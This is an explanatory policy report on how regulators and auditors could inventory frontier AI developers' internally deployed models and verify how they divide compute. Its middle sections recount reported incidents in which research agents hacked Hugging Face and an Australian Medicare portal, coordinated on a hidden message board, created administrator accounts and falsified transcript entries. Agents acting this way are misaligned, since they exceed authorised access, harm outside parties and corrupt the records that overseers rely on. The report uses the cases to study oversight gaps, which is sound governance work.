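One definition of internal deployment is making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that customers can also use. They would count any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition is more useful to an investigator,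 because a company can run the same weights with safeguards for customers and without them for its researchers.

### Why rules based on release miss internal use

Product rules usually apply when a company puts something on the market. A release also gives customers, independent researchers and journalists access to a model, and they may notice problems that the company hasn't reported. Internal deployment avoids both the product rules and this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules that let it escape oversight.

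One gap is that the laws don't clearly say which internal uses of a model they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so public transparency reports are due only on release. Under both laws, large developers are also expected to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the volume of requests or how far staff rely on the results. In Europe, the AI Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that a company runs internally. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the limits of its scope remain untested.

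The rules also treat a model as unchanged between assessments. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and connect it to new tools. Each change may be too small to trigger another assessment, even if together they make the model much more capable. The company also largely decides which changes matter. Job records could help a little, because each round of fine-tuning writes a checkpoint with a new hash, and a regulator could count these. But connecting the model to a new tool doesn't change the hash, so the count would miss it.

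The remaining gap is that a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists, and often only the company can reveal that it does. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a proposed federal law that would let officials request code, training data and weights, but only from companies they already knew were covered by it.

The table shows the provisions on internal use in the two state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, based on descriptions by Kwon and Casper and by Charnock and colleagues. Kwon and Casper wrote before New York amended its law, but the amendment kept the internal-use summaries.

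| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General framework | Must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | High-level description of the company's risk processes |
| Regular report | Confidential summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally every quarter | The same | Detailed model report, but only when a model goes on the market |
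| Incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

A European model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. A company does not have to write a report for a model that it keeps internal. New York also requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run. Based on these descriptions, none of the three requires companies to list their internal models with the compute and permissions of each.

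### Building an inventory from the records

Charnock and colleagues say there is no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. An investigator with access to the company's records could start with five questions, each of which needs a different record. These include records of serving jobs, which are long-running jobs that load a model and answer requests, and permission lists, which set out what each account may do, such as read source code, start jobs or reach the internet.

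| Question | Record that answers it | Record that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Which unreleased models are running? | Hash of each checkpoint that a job loaded | Model name in the gateway, which may be an alias |
| Since when? | First job or request that used that hash | Start time of the current serving job |
| For whom? | API keys in the gateway log, matched to the staff directory | Owner of the serving job, usually an engineering team |
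| On how much compute? | GPU-hours of the serving job, divided by model | GPU-hours alone, if the job hosts several models |
| With what permissions? | Permission list for the accounts that the model acts under, with past versions | Job records and gateway logs |

Suppose the investigator visits on 1 June and finds a serving job on 512 GPUs that has loaded two checkpoints. One checkpoint's hash matches the company's released model, but the other's matches no public model. The second checkpoint could still be a compressed copy of the released model, since compression changes the hash, so the investigator checks its lineage and finds that it is a new, larger model. The investigator also has to look for jobs that bypass the gateway.

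The serving job's start date is 18 May because an engineer restarted it that day. The gateway log contains requests for the new model as far back as 2 April, where the log begins because the company keeps only 60 days of entries. The training job saved the checkpoint on 20 February. The investigator can therefore say only that internal use began between 20 February and 2 April, unless archived job records show when a job first loaded the checkpoint.

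Compute is harder to assign because the two models share the chips, and token counts alone don't account for differences in model size. The job held 512 GPUs for the 14 days from 18 May to 1 June, or 172,032 GPU-hours. In that time, according to the gateway, the released model processed 450 billion tokens and the new one 50 billion. Splitting the GPU-hours in proportion to tokens gives the new model 10%, or about 17,000. If the new model has 400 billion active parameters and the released one 50 billion, the inference formula (two operations per parameter per token) gives 4 × 10^22 FLOP for the new model and 4.5 × 10^22 for the released one. The new model's share is then 47%, or about 81,000 GPU-hours. This second estimate still assumes that both models used the chips equally efficiently.

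### Shared keys, agents and tests

An API key identifies a person only if nobody else uses it. A team may put one key into a program that many people run, and the gateway then logs all their requests under the same name. Credentials for other internal services can also be shared. In its technical report on an attack by its own models in July 2026, OpenAI says that many research workloads shared one credential for the service that supplied their software packages. An investigator can't tell from a log of that credential's use alone which workload made a request.

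Agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a command line, make it harder to tell who is using which models. A researcher might submit one job in which an agent runs experiments under her account. If that agent starts 40 jobs, and each of those runs an agent that starts ten more, the scheduler will list 441 jobs under her name. A company can avoid this by giving agents their own accounts and recording, for every job, which job started it and which model made the request.

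Testing a model can also overlap with using it. An engineer might test a model by asking it to fix real bugs and then keep the fixes. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can go from experiment to routine use without any single moment that counts as deployment. An inventory that left out every job labelled "evaluation" would have missed the models behind the July attack, because they were being tested at the time. It would be safer to list every job in which a model can use tools, whatever the company calls it.

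### Comparison with proposed disclosures

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers about internally deployed models, covering capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. Job records and gateway logs can help answer only a few of them. A lineage graph can show whether an internal model descends from a released one, and permission lists can show roughly how many employees have access. Agent session logs might show whether agents work unsupervised for minutes or days.

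The records can also show what share of internal inference goes to internally deployed models. Charnock and colleagues propose letting developers measure this share in FLOP, GPU-hours or tokens, averaged over a month. In the example above, if only the new model did privileged work, its share would be 10% in tokens and 47% in FLOP. A developer that wanted to appear less dependent on its unreleased model could choose tokens, so a regulator should specify the unit.

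Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safety measures are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

None of these questions can be answered from compute records. Charnock and colleagues also considered two questions that the records could help answer, how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but ranked both lower.

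Their ranking makes sense for judging risk but is less convincing for checking what a company reports, because a claim that the company monitors all its internal models can't be tested without a list of those models. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to build and reconcile an inventory. After that, reporting the number of models and their start dates would add little work. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them, though evaluators embedded in the company might have that access.

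### GPU-hours and danger

GPU-hours measure how much a company uses a model. A job generating synthetic textbooks on 5,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 3.6 million GPU-hours and may have access only to text. An agent running on eight GPUs for a day takes 192 GPU-hours, but it could do far more harm if it has permission to change the company's production systems.

Compute is still somewhat relevant to risk. Charnock and colleagues note that more compute at answer time can make a model more capable, and that a shift of compute towards internal use may mean a company is automating its research. In the July evaluations, OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to take part in unauthorised communication as they used more reasoning tokens. But this finding is about compute per task, and a model's total compute could be the same for 100 very long tasks as for 30,000 short ones.

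Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal runs, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A job record wouldn't show whether an agent was working on one of these tasks or an easy one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and some ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small number of employees used the research model, so an inventory that ranked models by their human users would have placed it near the bottom. Yet *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports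 that the test launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the attack. According to its report, the first message on an improvised message board appeared on 12 May, and an internal team noticed an agent using such a board around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. Another alert on 5 July led responders to an internal service that had been compromised at administrator level, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

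OpenAI linked its agents to a breach at Hugging Face only on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands there and four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A new alert on 19 July had led OpenAI's investigators to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies made the connection when they compared their findings.

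Hugging Face also reconstructed the attack. Its account, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions recovered from its platform logs and from a sandbox the agents had used. OpenAI did not control the platform logs, so they are a useful check on OpenAI's account.

The clean-up tested whether OpenAI could tell which models were running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. The first search missed it even though the company knew what it was looking for and had a strong reason to find it. A search by checkpoint hash and lineage might have found it sooner than a search for busy services. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models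 had created. A list of the permissions granted by staff would not have included these accounts.

### The evidence that METR and Redwood used

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. They had no direct access to data on its infrastructure, but they could request datasets, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. From this evidence, they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Scheduler records and GPU-hours were not among their main sources.

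OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, selected by searching for any agent that had interacted with the board. To estimate how much was still missing, they chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An investigator could test an inventory of internal models the same way, by choosing gateway requests at random and looking for the job and checkpoint behind each.

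The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those times, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Many transcripts were also missing small parts, often because a container had restarted. Because there was so much text, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and some of those agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while.

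More seriously, about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

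OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is made in hindsight, but it suggests that the evidence was already in the transcripts and nobody read it in time.

### The Australian portal

OpenAI took longer to discover an earlier incident. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the incident in a review of past model activity, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face.

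OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company therefore took up to 54 days to learn what its agent had done. It waited another 29 days before emailing the government agency responsible, whose staff noticed the message the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

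The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so OpenAI had kept enough information to identify the June access weeks later. The run's chip allocation and running time alone would not have revealed that the agent had entered a government server, so someone had to examine what the agent did. If OpenAI had summarized its April-to-June internal risks at the start of July, it could have left out the Medicare incident in good faith.

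## Reporting how a company divides its compute

An inventory of internal models shows what a company is running, but not how much of its compute goes to safety research or to building the next model. Several researchers and at least one AI company have proposed that companies regularly report how they divide all their compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, safety work and internal use. A company would have to assign every job on every cluster to a category, whereas a training total covers only the jobs behind one model.

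### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%.

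Outsiders couldn't check the promise or the press report because OpenAI hadn't published how it divided its chips. If the team had its own account in the scheduler, job records could have shown how many GPU-hours it used, but not how many it was owed, because the promise was ambiguous. If OpenAI had 50,000 chips in July 2023, the promise could mean 10,000 chips running for four years (about 350 million GPU-hours). It could also mean a fifth of one year's capacity spread over the four years (about 88 million). If the company later grew to 200,000 chips, even the more generous reading would give the team only 5% of them.

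### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research and development (R&D). One is how a company distributes its compute, measured as the FLOP used for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. If only internal inference doubled, AI systems would probably be doing more of the company's research, whereas if customer inference doubled too, the company might simply have grown. But the balance between the two also depends on customer demand, and a more efficient model could do the same work with less compute.

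Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as "moderate to high", because companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan new clusters. The main work would be sorting the compute into categories. They suggest using one classifier (a program that assigns labels) to tag jobs submitted to a cluster and another to tag logs of internal chats and agents. They rate the metric's sensitivity as "high".

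Their categories describe what a job does, such as pre-training or evaluation, which a classifier can often work out from the job's code. But the categories don't separate safety research from other research, so the metric could not have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations. Of the R&D compute directed by AI agents, 12% went to safety. Both figures may be correct, but a company that reported only the second would appear twice as committed to safety.

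One week is also a short sample. If safety teams steadily use 3,000 chips and all R&D uses 50,000, their share is 6%. When a training run on 20,000 of those chips ends, the share rises to 10% without any new safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor such metrics.

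Much of the recent interest in this reporting comes from proposals for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers. Outsiders would need a breakdown of a company's compute to see whether it had moved compute to other work.

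*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every pacing proposal needs verified reports of how companies divide their compute. Even a rule that only requires approval for large training runs can fail if a company trains on chips nobody monitors. Lifland also thinks delaying only the large runs would be a mistake, because researchers would keep finding better methods through smaller experiments, and progress could jump once a large run was approved. On this view, regulators also need to know about the experiments, which may be spread over thousands of small jobs.

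### Dean and Larsen's procedure

Dean and Larsen published the most detailed proposal in November 2026. It begins with a database that covers all the compute a company uses. Every entry would list the GPU-hours, the chip type and the time window, and the other fields would depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Feeds into training? | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
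| R&D | Owner | Not required | Code and datasets | Not required | Not required | Jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | API key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with an exception | Yes | Not required |
| Internal inference | API key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with an exception | Yes | AI R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with an exception | Not required | Workloads it monitors |

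The exception is requests under "zero data retention", where the company agrees not to keep the text. With agents, the links would let an auditor follow a chain of jobs back to the first one. But R&D jobs have no field for the model, so this log wouldn't reliably show which checkpoint a training job started from. A company would still need separate lineage records to calculate a model's training compute.

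Next, the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. Without one, a promise like OpenAI's could be met with much less computing power than it suggests. Suppose a company has 20,000 H100s and 80,000 B300s and gives all the H100s to its safety team. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and a B300 has 2,250, so the team has 20% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power. Peak arithmetic speed isn't always the right basis for comparison, because generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can move data. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its conversion ratios.

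The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to decide which work advances capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

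The company also estimates idle compute, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that aren't in use yet. This requires hardware telemetry as well as job records, because a team may hold 2,000 chips over a weekend without running anything on them.

The result would be a split like the one in the first column below. Dean and Larsen also give a second example, in which the company has slowed its capabilities research. Neither example describes a real company.

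| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer conversations that the company trains on count towards capabilities, which brings the totals for capabilities to 66% and 20%. Internal inference has no row of its own because the company divides it between the two kinds of R&D. The breakdown that Chan and colleagues propose would show more about how much research AI agents are doing.

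Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the split every two weeks, for example. The report would explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, so that readers could judge whether the projects belonged there.

To discourage false reports, the company would at first include the disclosure in its published safety framework under California's SB 53. Later, the disclosure would move to financial filings or come under a regulation with stronger penalties. A company that classified doubtful jobs in its own favor could probably rely on SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements.

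Finally, an independent auditor checks the report. Lifland says the auditor must confirm the split for the compute it can see and make sure there is no other compute. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, it is small compared with a capabilities share of 66% but large compared with the 15% cap they discuss elsewhere. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

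### Jobs that are hard to classify

One sample entry in Dean and Larsen's database is a research job that used 12,400 GPU-hours and two files, evals.py and rl-envs-v2. The first file's name suggests an evaluation, and the second's suggests reinforcement learning environments. The job could have tested a finished model for dangerous abilities, trained a new one, or compared ways of training it.

Evaluations are difficult to classify because the same test can serve two purposes. A company might run a hacking test on a finished model to decide whether it is safe to release. It might also run the test every day during training and keep the training data that produced the best scores. The second use helps improve the model, so it counts as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's definition. The code and the chips could be identical in both cases, so an auditor would have to find out what the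 team did with the results.

Safety methods can also make a product better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities R&D. That would prevent companies from reporting capabilities work as safety work, but under a cap it would also discourage them from working on safety methods that customers want.

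When several teams use the same coding agent, one serving job supports both safety and capabilities work. The company can use the gateway's API keys to divide the agent's tokens between teams, and the links in the log to connect each session to the jobs it launched. But if a safety researcher asks the agent to speed up a data-loading program that everyone uses, the work benefits the whole company. Dean and Larsen's rule would put that session under capabilities, although the API key belongs to the safety team.

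Suppose the 64% for capabilities R&D in the first split includes 6 percentage points for evaluations that guide training, 3 for safety methods that improve the product, and 5 for a shared coding agent. A company that wanted to report more safety work could move these items to the safety category one at a time.

| What the company counts as safety work | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
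|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D only | 4% | 5.9% |
| Also evaluations that guide training | 10% | 14.7% |
| Also safety methods that improve the product | 13% | 19.1% |
| Also half of the coding agent | 15.5% | 22.8% |

Without running any job differently, the company could now claim to have kept a promise to devote 20% of its R&D compute to safety. Its reported capabilities R&D would also fall from 64% to 52.5% of all compute, which might look like a slowdown.

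Reclassifying work has a larger effect when a company is close to a cap. In the second split, capabilities take 20% of compute. Moving 5 percentage points of evaluations out of that category would let the company meet a 15% cap, but the capabilities total would then omit a quarter of its capabilities work.

Honest mistakes can also distort the figures. Suppose an automatic classifier mislabels 5% of the compute in each research category. In the first split, it would label 3.2 points of capabilities work as safety work, along with 3.8 of the 4 points of actual safety work. The reported safety share of R&D would be 10.3% instead of the true 5.9%, and almost half of the reported safety work would be capabilities research. Human reviewers could reduce the error by checking the largest jobs in the safety category first.

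Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. A classifier set up this way might mislabel 20% of safety work but only 1% of capabilities work. It would then report a safety share of 5.6%, much closer to the truth, because the lower error rate applies to the much larger category.

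They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer to exempt some activities, for two reasons. Exemptions let a company under a cap use its remaining compute for safety research, and outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both if these proved too hard to judge.

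Dropping the safety exemption would make a cap easier to enforce, but the report would no longer show how much compute went to safety. A regulator enforcing a cap can tolerate some safety work in the capabilities total, but someone checking a promise like OpenAI's needs little safety work counted as capabilities and little capabilities work counted as safety. One classification may not serve both purposes, so a company could publish a separate total for disputed work. In the example above, it would report 4% for safety, 50% for capabilities and 14% as disputed.

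Companies could also disguise research as serving customers. Lifland warns that a model available to customers could do AI research whose results the company then uses. A company could also do its research with another developer's model. The compute would then appear in the other developer's log as serving customers, and would not appear in the first company's log. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly state that they are not using outside compute in this way or misclassifying capabilities work.

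### Trade secrets and comparability

Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues explain that disclosure would reveal a company's resources relative to its competitors and how productive its research is. They note that many companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Publishing only percentages wouldn't always hide the total. If competitors estimated that a company used 100,000 chips to serve customers, and the company reported that this was 19% of its compute, they could work out that it had about 526,000 chips. A report every two weeks might also show when a large training run began.

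Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect individual companies and still show whether AI systems were taking over more research, but they couldn't show whether a particular company had kept a promise.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider the commercial concerns manageable because most leading developers already understand the general technical trends. They also argue that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs those concerns. They nevertheless oppose legally requiring companies to disclose this kind of information, and would limit public disclosure mandates to risk management. Under their approach, companies would decide whether to publish a compute split.

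A recent dispute over secrecy concerned more detailed information. METR, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted much of METR's report. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

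That argument is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for a few percentages. Anthropic had already published its own safety share in September. Agreements between competitors to limit research carry more legal risk because they can raise antitrust problems, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns.

Even honest reports from two companies may not be comparable. Anthropic includes evaluations in its 6%, while a company that followed Dean and Larsen would count many of them as capabilities work. Chan and colleagues also note that companies organise their research differently, so the same category can cover different activities. It would help if companies shared a definition or published their figures under more than one. Comparing one company's reports over time is safer, provided the company recalculates its old figures whenever it changes a category.

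A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglects safety. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. The safety share would also fall if a company doubled its compute for safety but tripled its compute for capabilities research. Reporting GPU-hours as well as percentages would show the increase in safety compute, but would reveal more about the company's size. Another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, the number of researchers on each team, could show a large safety effort that used little compute.

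## Checking that no compute is missing from the records

A breakdown of a company's compute covers only the chips in its records. If a company gives an auditor complete, accurate logs from two of its three data centres, nothing in them will reveal a model trained at the third.

The auditor therefore needs to know how much capacity the company has, and has to learn it from something other than the job records.

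### Accounting for every chip-hour

Reconciliation compares capacity with use:

installed chip-hours = logged use + idle time + downtime + unexplained remainder

Installed chip-hours are the hours since each chip became available, added up across all chips. Logged use comes from the job records. Idle time covers functional chips that have no job, while downtime covers chips that are broken or switched off. The remainder is the installed chip-hours left after subtracting logged use, idle time and downtime.

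An invented cluster of 100,000 H100s might produce these figures over ninety days:

| | GPU-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 216.0 | 100% |
| Logged use | 185.0 | 85.6% |
| Idle time | 12.0 | 5.6% |
| Downtime | 8.2 | 3.8% |
| Unexplained remainder | 10.8 | 5.0% |

Compute that remains unaccounted for may have an innocent explanation. Engineers sometimes log in to machines directly to test them, a repair team may remove machines without noting the date, and a database outage can make the scheduler drop records.

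A small remainder can also be misleading, because errors may cancel out. If double counting on shared chips adds 3% of capacity to logged use and a hidden run takes 5%, the remainder will be only 2%. The auditor can avoid this by reconciling each machine's hours separately. With eight chips per machine, the cluster has 12,500 machines and 27 million machine-hours. A simple program can check that each hour belongs to a job, idle time or downtime.

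Idle time and downtime need evidence from outside the scheduler, which usually supplies both figures. If someone starts a training program directly on machines that the scheduler lists as idle, no compute will appear to be missing. Telemetry from those machines would show them drawing far more power than idle machines do.

If every chip-hour is accounted for and none is attributed to a large training run, no capacity was left for one. A full accounting can therefore support a negative claim, such as "we trained no model above the threshold this year", which no single job record could prove.

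*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this kind of proof into the chips. A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second processor that can read all data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The second processor would sign statements about the chip's work, and any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. Many chips could combine their statements into one, which could show, for example, that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. An owner could also show that nobody had ever trained a model above some threshold on a particular set of these devices.

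The proof would cover only that set of devices. An auditor would no longer have to rely on the scheduler for a chip's hours, but would still need to know whether the company had other chips. Petrie and colleagues also expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated their rules can be.

### What the remainder could hide

At 40% MFU, the 10.8 million unexplained GPU-hours in the example could have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. An error of 5% here could hide the training of an entire model with systemic risk, though the same error might be acceptable in an internal budget.

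The acceptable error, as a share of the fleet's total compute, shrinks as a company buys more chips, because the thresholds stay the same. Dividing a threshold by the fleet's total compute gives the share that would be enough to reach it.

| H100s | Total compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Share that could reach 10^25 | Share that could reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 33% | More than the whole fleet |
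| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.33% | 3.3% |

Dean and Larsen hoped to limit the error in a company's reported compute split to about 6%. If 6% of a million-chip fleet went unexplained, the company could hide about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, well above California's threshold.

A longer run makes the problem worse, because the thresholds apply to a model's total compute and a company could continue a hidden run from one quarter to the next. With 100,000 chips, leaving 0.8% of compute unexplained for a year would be enough to cross the European threshold. An auditor who accepted a 3% gap every quarter would not notice it.

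The distribution of the missing hours also matters. If 5,000 connected chips are missing from the records for the full ninety days, they could have trained a large model. If every machine is missing three minutes of each hour, the cause is more likely to be how the system measures time, because large training runs need many chips at once. Scattered hours could still be used to generate synthetic data, since each machine can do that alone whenever it is free. At 10% MFU, 10.8 million scattered GPU-hours could provide 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for generating data, more than a third of the European threshold.

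### Chip purchases

Invoices and delivery notes are the most direct outside evidence of how many chips a company has. An auditor can compare the serial numbers on these documents with those in the company's inventory and those of the machines listed in its scheduler.

Governments already collect some of this information for export control. A US rule on licences for certain advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026) requires an independent laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the country. That would help an auditor establish the chips' peak speed as well as their number.

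Delivery dates can differ from the dates when chips start work. Suppose 20,000 chips arrive on day 30 of a quarter but the company doesn't connect them until day 60. Counting from delivery adds 14.4 million GPU-hours of capacity that didn't exist, about twice what it takes to pass the European threshold at 40% MFU. The company can correctly call those hours downtime, but the auditor needs installation records to confirm that the chips weren't running.

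Purchase records are weaker evidence if a company buys chips through subsidiaries, second-hand or from smugglers. Companies that design their own chips have no invoice from a chip seller, but they usually pay an outside manufacturer to make them, and the manufacturer knows how many it shipped.

### Cloud bills and provider records

For rented chips, the provider's bill can supply the installed chip-hours, because customers pay for reserved chips even when they are idle. If providers also measured each customer's use, as Heim and colleagues think they could, the auditor could check the logged use against an outside figure too.

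A cloud provider's bills help only if the auditor knows the company uses that provider. The company's payments can reveal providers the auditor doesn't know about, because large amounts of compute are expensive. At two dollars per GPU-hour, even the seven million GPU-hours used to train a model at the European threshold cost about $14 million. An auditor could search the ledger for payments to cloud companies, data centre landlords and electricity suppliers. The auditor would also need to check investment contracts, because compute that an investor provides in exchange for shares may not appear as an ordinary payment.

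### Electricity

Electricity meters measure a site's activity without relying on its job records. If an H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.5 when idle, the logged use and idle time in the example above would consume about 265 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The unexplained chip-hours would add 5.4 GWh if the chips were idle and 15.1 GWh if they were training.

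The difference is less than 4% of the site's electricity, which is too small to be reliable evidence. If ordinary jobs drew 5% less power than the auditor assumed, they would use 13 GWh less, enough to mask the hidden run. Hot weather could also distort the comparison by increasing the need for cooling.

Electricity use is better at revealing a whole site that the company left out. The same 5,000 chips would draw about seven megawatts in a building of their own, and the local utility would notice that much demand from a supposedly empty warehouse. The utility couldn't tell from the meter whether the machines were training a model or doing work unrelated to AI. A site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records, but it would have to buy fuel.

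According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), US export guidance from May 2025 advised chip sellers to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely. On the assumptions used here, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,100 H100s and pass the European threshold in 41 days.

Some governments are beginning to require such data. DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* reports on one proposal. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose both their GPU imports and power use. The two figures would be especially useful together, because if a site used much more power than its declared chips could draw, its operator would need to explain the difference. But where several companies share a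 building, the site's total doesn't show which of them used the electricity.

### Network and site inspection

Network traffic can help distinguish training from serving customers. A site that answers queries exchanges data with the outside world all day, while a site training a model may use just as much power with very little outside traffic. But a site generating synthetic data for internal use could look much the same as one training a model.

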